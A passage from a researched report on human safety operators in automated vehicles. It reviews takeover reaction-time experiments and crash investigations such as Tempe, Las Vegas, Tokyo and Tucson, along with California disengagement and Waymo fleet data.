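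The two results are compatible because the drivers faced different problems. In the obstacle test, the car steered normally and the driver had to decide to override it. When a car starts to drift, a driver holding the wheel may feel the problem and correct it without much thought. Pipkorn and colleagues had suggested that hands on the wheel might help more with steering failures.

Taking over is harder still on a bend. In the simulator experiment in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the system reached its steering limit partway round a curve, and all 32 drivers moved into the oncoming lane. Their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, lengthened by the time needed to get their hands to the wheel. These reactions were faster than the average in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, but still too slow to keep the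 car in its lane.

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator study, hands-off drivers responded later to hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out, and with less time to spare, than people who were driving manually. A safety operator is there as a substitute for an ordinary driver, but may brake too late for a hazard that they would have braked for in time if they had been driving.

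### Professional truck drivers

Few experiments have used professional drivers. In the best of them, truck drivers appeared very quick to take over. Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020), in *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*, recruited 27 professional truck drivers and analysed data from 20. Their average age was 47, and they drove almost 64,000 kilometres a year. Each drove a Mercedes truck with prototype automation around a high-speed test track in Germany that other vehicles were also using. While the truck drove itself, they could play a geography quiz on a mounted tablet.

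At the end of most straights, the truck gave a ten-second countdown before the driver had to take over. At other times, a red warning and a continuous tone signaled that the driver had to take control immediately. In the most critical tests, the truck also swerved suddenly. Drivers put their hands on the wheel and made their first response in under 2.4 seconds. When the truck swerved, they first responded after an average of 0.81 seconds. In an earlier simulator study by the same group, truck drivers took over 755 times, nearly always within 2.82 seconds.

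Lotz and colleagues describe these as reaction times under optimal conditions, which is fair. The automation ran only on the four-kilometre straights, so at the track's minimum speed of 90 km/h it drove for at most about two minutes and 40 seconds at a time. The researchers were confident that passive fatigue did not occur. Every takeover came with an alarm, and the drivers knew one could sound at any moment. A "first reaction" could be as little as a light pull on the wheel. Two of the three researchers worked for Daimler Truck, which makes Mercedes trucks.

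So professional drivers can react quickly when an alarm sounds, but the study did not test whether they would notice a failure that triggered no alarm after hours of watching. They may be less likely to over-trust the system than the drivers in Sweden were. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026) describes truckers as less tolerant of automation that departs from established practice, for example by braking abruptly downhill. A sceptical operator might step in sooner when the truck makes a mistake, but might also step in more often when there is no need.

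Researchers at the University of California, Davis are developing measures for safety drivers. Their *Human-Centered Safety Metrics for Autonomous Trucks* proposes recording how often these drivers take over successfully and how often they fail to acknowledge an alert, both in simulations and on the road. These data would be far more useful for understanding safety drivers than another experiment on students.

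### Takeovers in real traffic

Ordinary drivers take over from Level 2 systems every day. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 video clips of such takeovers by 364 drivers. They kept the 6,206 clips in which the driver kept following the lane or the car ahead, and excluded those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

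In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted while the system was still on, without waiting for it to hand over, and the system then switched off.

Wang and Zhou also measured time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

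This does not mean that the drivers made things worse, because the time to collision can keep falling even when a driver is handling the situation well. If the gap is *s*, the closing speed is *c*, and the car slows at a rate *b* relative to the one ahead, the time to collision changes at a rate of −1 + *sb*/*c*², so it keeps falling until *b* reaches *c*²/*s*. With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres a second, a driver would need to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more to stop it from falling. Half that rate, applied immediately and held, would be just enough to avoid hitting the car ahead.

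The finding shows that the danger often peaks after the person has taken control. Wang and Zhou estimated that the situation took a median of 2.1 seconds to recover, and that about a quarter of cases had not recovered within five seconds. So a company that counts every takeover as a success once the operator touches the brake is judging the outcome too early.

Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 97 of those the system's recorded data did not match the video because the vehicle ahead was missing from the data, appeared late or was in the wrong place. In these cases a person apparently dealt with something the automation had misread, which is what supporters of safety operators expect them to do. The dataset can't show how often people fail to do this, because it leaves out drivers who never took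 over. Drivers also have to take over from Level 2 systems far more often than operators should have to in a Level 4 truck, which keeps Level 2 drivers in practice.

### Distance at motorway speed

The table shows how far a truck at 65 mph would travel during some of these reaction times.

| Situation | Time to first action | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Truckers in a sudden swerve, with an alarm (Lotz and colleagues) | 0.81 s | 24 m |
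| Average of 520 group means (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.72 s | 79 m |
| Silent failure, hands on the wheel (Hussain and colleagues) | 3.7 s | 108 m |
| Silent failure, hands off the wheel (Hussain and colleagues) | 8.5 s | 247 m |
| Slowest driver when nothing was urgent (Eriksson and Stanton) | 25.7 s | 747 m |

A loaded truck braking at 4.5 metres per second squared, a plausible rate on a dry road, would need another 94 metres to stop. An operator with an average take-over time would therefore need about 173 metres in total.

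At full speed, the truck would cover 291 metres in ten seconds, so an operator given a ten-second warning could stop with almost 120 metres to spare.

When the automation fails without warning, the operator has only as long as the hazard is visible to react. If a stopped car comes into view three seconds ahead, as in the Swedish test, it is 87 metres away at 65 mph. An operator who takes 2.72 seconds to react begins to brake with eight metres left and hits the car at about 62 mph. Even one who reacts in 0.81 seconds hits it at about 37 mph, unless there is room to steer around it. An alert human driver would also struggle, and the best protection is for the truck to slow down before its view is blocked.

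If the steering fails without warning, there may be even less time. A truck 2.6 metres wide in the middle of a standard 3.7-metre lane has about 55 centimetres on each side. If it drifts by one degree, it crosses the line in roughly a second. After 3.7 seconds, the average time Hussain and colleagues' hands-on drivers took to act, it would be more than a metre into the next lane. Their test car must have drifted more slowly, since those drivers all acted before it crossed the line.

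An operator is much more likely to succeed when a problem develops gradually. If a truck heads towards a closed lane or starts to slow for no reason, an attentive operator has several seconds to see what is happening and act.

### What improves performance

Researchers have measured the effects of several measures. The figures in seconds come from Zhang and colleagues and compare conditions within the same experiments.

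| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| An alert with sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone | 1.41 s faster |
| Nothing held in the hands, compared with a phone or other device | 1.33 s faster |
| Eyes open and alert, compared with eyes closed | 1.19 s faster |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Any takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Hands on the wheel | 4.8 s faster in a silent failure (Hussain and colleagues), but no fewer crashes into an obstacle (Pipkorn and colleagues) |
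| Reminders to watch the road | Eyes stayed on the road, but 28 per cent still crashed (Victor and colleagues) |

The figures for sound, vibration and closed eyes each come from five or fewer studies. A phone ban is inexpensive and clearly worthwhile, as the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had already suggested.

Earlier alerts produced the most impressive result. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022, *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*) repeated the balloon-car test with a system that asked drivers to take over either 9 or 18 seconds before the obstacle. None of the 33 drivers who received a request crashed, although they had been free to read or use a phone. In the earlier test, without a request, 8 of the 30 drivers who met the balloon car hit it. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0015),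 but the two tests used different participants and automation. With only 33 drivers, the true crash rate could be as high as 9 per cent. Drivers who received the 18-second request also started to brake sooner, some before they could see the obstacle.

But a system can only warn of a problem it has detected. A Level 4 truck that detects an impending collision nine seconds ahead can brake by itself. An alert would help the operator more if it came from separate equipment that could detect what the main system had missed, much as Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms". Such equipment could also apply the brakes, but that creates other problems. In the second part of the study on accident reconstruction, a car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 drivers failed to override it with the accelerator. Half of the 32 had been told how the system worked.

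**Training and practice.** Victor and colleagues' results suggest that explaining a system's limits in a classroom is not enough. Practice seems to help more, since Zhang and colleagues found that people were a second faster the second time they took over. But the second takeover usually came soon after the first, when participants had learned to expect one, and anticipating a request saved about half a second by itself. An operator who last took over three weeks ago may have lost much of the benefit. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, regular practice in a simulator, which must be realistic if operators need fast reactions. A trucking company could easily have its operators drive part of each route. Zhang and colleagues' figure only compares a first takeover with a second, so it doesn't measure how much skill this would preserve over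 months.

**Driver-facing cameras.** The European Union has required drowsiness warnings in new vehicles since July 2024 and distraction warnings since July 2026, according to *Driver-Net* (2025). The Swedish experiments are a reasonable test of such warnings, because a researcher watched each driver on video and sent a reminder when the driver looked away from the road. The reminders worked as intended but did not prevent the crashes. A camera can detect that an operator is asleep or looking at a phone, but not whether an operator who is watching the road has understood that the truck won't stop.

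*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists a fatigue management programme for vehicle operators among the company's safety practices. The vigilance experiments suggest that limits on hours would have to be strict to do much good. If detection falls by up to 30 per cent within 40 minutes, an eight-hour limit would come far too late, and an operator needs relief from watching several times in a morning. Greenlee and colleagues did not test whether a break restores attention, so the benefit of swapping operators every half hour is unknown.

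In a two-person crew, the second crew member offers another chance to notice a hazard. If each person independently missed 12 per cent of hazards, as the best group did in its first ten minutes, both would miss about 1.4 per cent. In practice the figure would be higher, because both are watching the same truck and may both trust it to stop. The second crew member also has to speak before the driver can react, which takes a second or more. A conductor like Torc's, who watches the driver as well as the test, has a better chance of spotting drowsiness, which develops over minutes and leaves time to pause the run.

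## Crash investigations with an operator on board

Crash investigations show how paid operators acted in real emergencies, whereas volunteers in takeover experiments know that nobody will die if they react late. Investigators have reconstructed the operators' actions from sensor logs, cabin video and interviews. In the best-documented cases, the operators failed for different reasons. One was not watching the road, another could not reach the controls, some had almost no time to act, and others took over but made a mistake.

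### Tempe: an operator looking at a phone

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, alone behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, matched the car's data to video of Vasquez. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

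| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Classes her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Classes her as a vehicle again | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
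| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, then expects her to travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as an unknown object partly in its lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in its path; can no longer steer around her; holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
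| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator steers | Turns the wheel; car is at 39 mph |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had limited emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt application of the brakes, the system waited one second. During that second it checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm sounded when the second began. If the system still could not avoid the collision within its limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. Had the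 car braked at 7 metres per second squared starting 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 17 mph instead of 39, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

Vasquez could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from Herzberg, with nothing blocking the view. NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time. That limit seems cautious. At the braking rate police measured on that road, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, so the operator had about 2.7 seconds before having to brake. This is almost exactly the average take-over time in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined. An operator who reacted in that time would have stopped just short of Herzberg or hit her at low speed.

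The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the operator would also have had to decide that the car would not brake, and the drivers who crashed in the Swedish test-track experiments misjudged this. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, so had good reason to expect the car to cope.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash.

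The NTSB described this distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the lax monitoring of reliable systems that Bainbridge had warned about. Complacency may explain how the habit developed over months. Fading attention during the trip does not explain the distraction, because Vasquez had put the phone in place about 15 minutes before setting off.

### How Uber removed the other safeguards

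Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One watched the road, while the other followed the car's route on a laptop and noted unusual events. About five months before the crash, Uber gave the operator a tablet for making notes and removed the second person, which let it put more cars on the road with the same staff. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and took away someone who might have spotted Herzberg. A second person would probably also have objected to the operator watching the television show.

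Uber could also have caught the problem by reviewing the cabin camera's recordings. It banned phones and required operators to hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance reward in late 2017.

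Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its automated system was on, and relied on the operator to intervene instead. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movements, assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

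The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also limited each operator to four hours a shift in the driver's seat. The driving system could now brake hard to soften a collision, and Volvo's safeguards stayed on.

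In Uber's simulation of the crash, the car with the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. This supports fixing the automation before relying on operators, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and its engineers already knew the details of the crash.

### Las Vegas: a horn out of reach

On 8 November 2017, an automated shuttle in Las Vegas was on its first day of carrying the public when its attendant, who was watching the road, saw a delivery truck reversing into an alley ahead and recognised the danger. NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) records that the shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres and began to slow at 30. Its makers had programmed it to stop three metres from an obstacle. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution when the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the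 truck and barely moving.

As the truck kept approaching, the attendant and the seven passengers waved at its driver, and the attendant slapped the window. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre struck it. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles stayed in service.

The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals. To drive it or sound the horn, the attendant needed a hand-held controller, which was in an enclosed compartment at one end of the cabin. The attendant considered switching to manual control but thought there was too little time. The operating company, Keolis, did not intend manual mode to be used in emergencies. But when it applied to import the shuttle, Keolis had told federal regulators that its trained drivers would be positioned where they could take control if needed.

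Eleven seconds is plenty of time to sound a horn, and perhaps enough to back away if the controller is already in hand. An ordinary bus driver would probably have at least sounded the horn. The emergency stop was of little use because the shuttle was about to stop anyway, and pressing it also switched off the motor. The manufacturer's staff in Lyon could watch the shuttle's cameras live, but they did not drive it remotely because the network delay made that unsafe.

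The NTSB blamed the collision mainly on the truck driver, who had seen the shuttle approaching and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. The agency listed the attendant's inability to take manual control in an emergency as a contributing cause. Keolis then required attendants to take out the controller at the start of every trip. A horn that the shuttle could sound automatically might have worked as well.

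### Tokyo: three buttons and no steering

Toyota gave its operators more training but still little control. During the 2021 Olympics and Paralympics, its automated buses carried athletes around their village in Tokyo at up to 19 km/h. The buses operated at Level 2, so the operator was responsible for watching the road. In automatic mode, the operator could not steer or accelerate freely. A touchscreen had buttons to set off and slow down, and a separate physical button triggered an emergency stop.

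On 26 August 2021, a bus was turning right at a junction without traffic lights when Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, walked into its side and suffered a minor leg injury. The official investigation, 自動運転車事故調査委員会's *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), describes the sequence:

1. The bus slowed for the crossing and had almost stopped when the operator pressed the button to set off again.
2. This removed the adjoining pavement from the area in which an obstacle would make the bus brake. The system still monitored the part of the crossing in its lane until the bus reached it.
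3. As the bus accelerated, Kitazono turned towards the crossing, about four seconds before the bus finally stopped.
4. The operator pressed the slow-down button just before Kitazono stepped into the road. Investigators judged this too late.

According to Toyota (2021), the bus then detected Kitazono and braked automatically, and the operator also applied the emergency brakes, but the bus did not stop in time. *Toyota's e-Palette hits a blind Paralympian* (*The Next Web*, 2021) had reported Toyota's claim that the collision happened under manual control. The claim was misleading because, although the operator could choose when to set off, the system still steered and accelerated the bus.

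Restarting the bus shifted responsibility for watching the pavement from the machine to the operator at a critical moment. The operator could compensate only by braking earlier or waiting longer before setting off. The Japanese investigators recommended giving people enough control to drive properly whenever they are responsible for driving.

They also criticised the arrangements outside the bus. Toyota had asked for traffic lights at the junction, but the organisers used guides instead. The security company had trained the guides to hold back pedestrians, although pedestrians had priority. The guide at the crossing did not call out to Kitazono, and Toyota acknowledged that the two guides there could not watch everyone. The organisers increased the number of guides at junctions from six to more than 20. Toyota added crew to the buses and gave operators manual control over speed and stopping.

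The emergency button cut all power to stop the bus as quickly as possible, which also erased the detailed sensor data from the crash before the bus could save it. Designers of emergency controls for operators should make sure that the recorder has its own power.

### Tucson: a swerve at motorway speed

The safety driver of a TuSimple truck in Tucson, Arizona, had almost no time to react, unlike the operators in Las Vegas and Tokyo, who had seconds in which better controls might have helped. On 6 April 2022 the truck was travelling at about 65 mph on Interstate 10 when it suddenly turned left and hit a concrete barrier. According to the company's internal report, which the Wall Street Journal described that August, someone in the cab had not restarted the automated system properly before switching it on, and the system carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old.

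If a truck at that speed points five degrees away from its lane, it moves sideways at about 2.5 metres a second and crosses a lane in a second and a half. The professional drivers on Daimler's test track, who were forewarned, took 0.81 seconds to react. Even a driver that quick would begin to respond only after the truck had moved two metres sideways. The crew's best chance to prevent the crash was to restart the system correctly before the truck set off under automatic control.

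TuSimple attributed the crash to human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that this was misleading, because the software should have rejected such an old command and should not have allowed so sharp a turn at that speed. Fixing the software is the more useful remedy, because software can check the age of a command every time, even when a person skips a step in the restart procedure.

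A similar failure had already happened in Hitachi, Japan, in December 2020. Staff forgot to restart an automated bus's positioning equipment, according to a table of trial crashes in a webinar document from Nagoya University (2022). Without data on its position or direction, the bus turned sharply right and hit a guardrail.

### Mountain View and other mistaken interventions

An attentive operator with working controls caused a crash in Mountain View, California, on 19 October 2018. A Waymo test car was in the middle lane when a car on its left began to move across in front of it. The test driver took over and steered right, into a motorcyclist who was coming up from behind to pass. The motorcyclist went to hospital with injuries.

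Waymo's chief executive at the time, John Krafcik, wrote afterwards that the automated system had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle. In Waymo's simulation, the system avoided both by slowing down and moving slightly within its lane. The company had an interest in this result, but it is plausible, because a car's sensors can monitor both sides at once, whereas a person startled by something on the left may steer right without checking the mirror.

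Taking over does not guarantee better driving at low speed either. According to Nagoya University, an operator in Otsu, Japan, steered and braked an automated bus during a U-turn in August 2020 but misjudged its width and hit a fence post. In another Japanese trial, an operator saw that a bus was getting too close to a stop and pressed the ordinary stop button instead of the emergency one. The bus braked too gently and hit the kerb.

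That case comes from *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025), a collection by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). It also describes an operator who took over to pass a stopped vehicle, kept driving manually, and failed to stop before a level crossing, where the barrier came down against the bus. The takeover had worked, but the operator then made an ordinary driving mistake that automated driving might have avoided.

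An intervention can also cause one collision while preventing a worse one. Before the Tempe crash, an oncoming vehicle entered the lane of an Uber test car, and the car's operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. NTSB counts this as one of only two incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which Uber's car struck something while testing in automated mode, excluding the crash that killed Herzberg. If the oncoming vehicle would otherwise have hit the test car, steering away was a good decision, since hitting a parked car is better than a head-on collision. This is probably the clearest case here of an operator helping, though NTSB's brief description doesn't show whether the automated system would have avoided the oncoming vehicle by itself.

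### Operators who misunderstood what the system was doing

Several of the Japanese operators did not know whether they or the system was driving. In one of MLIT's cases, the operator accidentally switched a vehicle to manual mode on a straight road and did not notice. The vehicle drifted left and hit a roadside structure because nobody was steering. In another, the operator drove around a parked car and then tried to switch automated driving back on. The vehicle did not meet the conditions for this, so it stayed in manual mode. Believing the system would steer through the next bend, the operator did not steer, and the vehicle hit a structure.

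Taking over only some of the controls caused other failures. One operator steered around a stopped vehicle on a hill but left the accelerator under automatic control. When the road ahead cleared, the vehicle changed down a gear and accelerated sharply, and a passenger fell and was injured. In another case, an operator was working the pedals while the system steered. Part of the software failed and turned the wheel the wrong way, but the vehicle could not make its automatic safe stop because the operator was controlling the pedals. The operator then grabbed the wheel and braked, but too late to avoid a collision.

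An operator can also disable a safeguard without realising it. In Tokyo in March 2020, an automated bus detected a parked car, but its operator had switched to manual mode, which turned off automatic braking. The operator's emergency stop came too late, according to Nagoya University.

Uber's system handled this more simply, by giving the operator full control after any movement of the wheel or pedals. That avoids divided control, but an accidental nudge could switch off the automation. A clear sound when control passes in either direction would help, and so would leaving emergency braking on in both modes. MLIT recommends warnings that let people notice their mistakes, automatic obstacle avoidance that is always on, and vehicles that are easy to take over.

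The failures in these crashes call for different remedies:

| Type of failure | Main examples | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Tempe | Second crew member, live checks on attention, emergency braking left on |
| No usable control | Las Vegas; partly Tokyo | Horn, brakes and steering within reach |
| Too little time | Tucson, Hitachi | Software that rejects dangerous commands; automatic restart checks |
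| Wrong or late intervention | Mountain View, Otsu; partly Tokyo | Practice in the actual vehicle; help from its sensors during a takeover |
| Confusion about who is driving | Japanese trials | Clear alerts; no partial takeovers; braking that works in every mode |

Some crashes belong in more than one row. In Tokyo the operator braked late, but the system was also no longer monitoring the pavement, and the operator could not steer. Vasquez had only about a second left after looking up, but time was short because of inattention.

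A rule that only requires a trained person on board would address none of these failures, because a trained person was already there. California's vetoed bills would not have limited how long an operator could watch without a break, or required the company to check that the operator was watching.

### After the impact

Investigators recorded far less about what operators did after the vehicle stopped. In Tempe, Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after hitting Herzberg, and the car stopped 189 feet (58 metres) past the point of impact. The emergency centre received a 911 call at 10:00, about two minutes after the crash. Police arrived at 10:04 and the fire department at 10:08. Herzberg died at the scene from multiple blunt-force injuries. The NTSB considered the emergency response timely, but did not record in its chronology who called 911 or whether anyone gave first aid before the police arrived.

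Four to eight minutes is long enough for first aid to matter in some crashes, such as when a victim is bleeding heavily. The NTSB described Uber's three-week training course as covering company policies, vehicle handling, the system's limits and the test routes, but did not mention first aid. Toyota gave its bus operators about five hours of training in helping the injured, as well as 33 hours of driving and simulator practice at its own site and 98 hours of online classes.

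The Las Vegas shuttle carried a first aid kit and a fire extinguisher, but nobody needed either. The attendant's duties included reporting injuries and looking after passengers. Those duties might have been the most useful part of the job after a worse collision with seven people on board, but this crash provides no evidence either way.

Under Toyota's procedure, the operator reported an emergency stop to a control room, which told every other bus to pull in at the nearest stop. Specialists came to recover the stopped bus, so an operator who had used the emergency button could not quickly move the bus, even if it was in the way. A truck with the same procedure might need a recovery crew despite having a licensed driver in the cab.

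### Who takes the blame

After a crash, an operator may become the person everyone else can blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers, even though that person had limited control over what happened.

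Vasquez's case after the Tempe crash partly fits this. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide a year later. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. No court convicted anyone for removing the second crew member, disabling Volvo's emergency braking or failing to review the videos.

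But Vasquez was at fault. Her main task was to watch the road, and she broke a clear rule by watching a television show instead. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal post about the case, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. That question fits Tucson better, since an attentive operator in Tempe would have had between two and four seconds to respond, by NTSB's estimate. The unfairness is that the others got off so lightly, even though several of Uber's decisions had made a lapse by one operator much more likely to kill someone.

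Elish's argument fits the Tokyo crash better. Police referred the Toyota operator to prosecutors on suspicion of negligent driving causing injury. They concluded that the operator's negligence had caused the collision and that the bus's functions and structure had no problems, according to Jiji Press' *選手村事故、書類送検 自動運転バス操作のトヨタ社員* (2022). The operator admitted the charge. The official investigators agreed that the operator reacted too late, but they also named the guides' training, the poor planning of the junction and confusion over who had priority. They discussed the bus's obstacle detection and braking among the causes as well. A bus with no faults can still be badly designed for its operator if it stops monitoring the pavement as soon as the operator presses a button.

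The two investigations reached different conclusions partly because they had different purposes. Police had to decide whether a person had broken the law, while the official investigators wanted to prevent similar crashes. The NTSB likewise does not assign legal fault, and courts cannot use its accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. People tend to merge the two kinds of finding in public discussion, and then take "the operator was negligent" to mean that the vehicle was safe.

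This matters for laws that would require operators, because companies might accept a duty to keep someone on board if that person also takes the legal risk. Employing an operator would then give the company some legal protection, whether or not the operator could prevent crashes. Legislators could reduce this danger by making the company responsible for providing usable controls, realistic hours and supervision, and by treating the automated system as the driver while it is on, as Florida does. They would still need to hold operators responsible for what operators fully control, such as whether they watch television.

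### The rescues that investigators never see

Investigators seldom open a case unless there has been a collision, so the operator in each of these cases had failed to prevent one. Suppose a fleet's automation misses 1,000 serious hazards and its operators handle 990 of them. Investigators could then write ten reports about operators who failed and none about those who succeeded. If the operators had handled only 500, the individual reports might look much the same. Crash reports can show how a takeover fails, but not how often, because they seldom cover the takeovers that succeed.

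Crash investigations leave out emergency stops that don't involve a crash. In Tokyo, operators pressed the emergency stop button 42 times during the Olympic period and three times during the Paralympics, including on the day of the crash. At most a few of those presses involved a collision that anyone investigated. Some of the rest probably prevented an injury. Others may have been unnecessary, and a needless hard stop can throw a standing passenger to the floor. The count doesn't show how many presses were of each kind. Companies' records of when operators intervened, and what would have happened otherwise, are a better source.

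The cases also became public for different reasons, which affects the kinds of failure they show. The Japanese authorities chose the Tokyo collision partly because it attracted so much press coverage. NTSB would not normally have investigated a minor bump like the one in Las Vegas, but made an exception because the shuttle was automated, its deputy director of highway safety, Kris Poland, explained in Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision* (2019). Waymo published its own account of Mountain View, which favoured its software over its driver. The details of Tucson, which reflected badly on TuSimple, came from an internal document that reached a newspaper.

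Japan's ministry has tried to collect the less serious cases as well. It knew of eight incidents connected with automated driving functions in the trials from 2022 to 2024, five of them in the final year as trials expanded, and warns that the count includes only those it heard about. Most of the cases it describes involved a scraped kerb, a broken mirror or a damaged bumper, and an American safety board would probably never have investigated them. These cases also provide the clearest evidence of confusion between manual and automatic control.

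## Fleet records of operators and monitors

A company's vehicles record every takeover and every collision, so its records include the rescues that investigators never see. They also include the miles on which nothing went wrong, so researchers can calculate rates from them. However, it is hard to work out what would have happened without the person on board.

### California's disengagement reports

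Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements. These companies covered more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports about half as many for the previous year, 4,498,066 miles, including 3,945,171 with a safety driver.

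A disengagement is reportable if the driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. Switching the automation off at the end of a shift does not count. Companies have to judge the cases in between. If a car slows for a pedestrian who is only waiting for a bus, and the driver takes over to keep traffic moving, companies may disagree about whether the driver acted out of concern or convenience.

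The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. A company that tells its drivers to step in at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if its vehicles are better. A company that tests in the middle of San Francisco will also report more than one that tests on quiet suburban roads. The reports omit testing on private roads and in other states, as well as all driving under deployment permits, which cover commercial service.

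Even one company's figures are hard to compare from year to year. Nuro, which is supplying the automation for a planned Uber robotaxi service, averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes Uber's plans. Nuro's system may have got worse, or the company may have moved its tests to harder streets to prepare for the new service.

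Early reports also included reaction times, measured from the moment the system alerted the driver to a failure. Vinayak Dixit and colleagues analysed them in 2016 and found an average of 0.83 seconds, almost the same as for the truckers on Daimler's test track when their truck swerved. Reaction times grew longer as test mileage increased, which fits Bainbridge's warning about reliable systems. However, these drivers, like the truckers, were responding to an alarm.

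Before adopting its new rules in April 2026, the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with other measures. One counts hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, on roads with limits of 35 mph and above. Companies would report it for tests both with and without a driver, so the two could at least be compared on the same scale. None of the proposed measures records how quickly the driver reacted or whether a takeover prevented anything.

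### Waymo's simulated crashes

A disengagement matters for safety only if something bad would have happened without it. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), who all worked for Waymo, tried to find out how often that was true. They studied 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph.

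For each disengagement, they worked through these steps:

1. They gave Waymo's software the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the operator took over, and simulated what the car would have done next. They used the software version that had been running in the car that day.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it did, they considered whether the other person would have reacted to the simulated car. A driver behind it, for example, would probably have braked if it had slowed. In such cases they replaced the recorded path with one from a model of how people try to avoid collisions.
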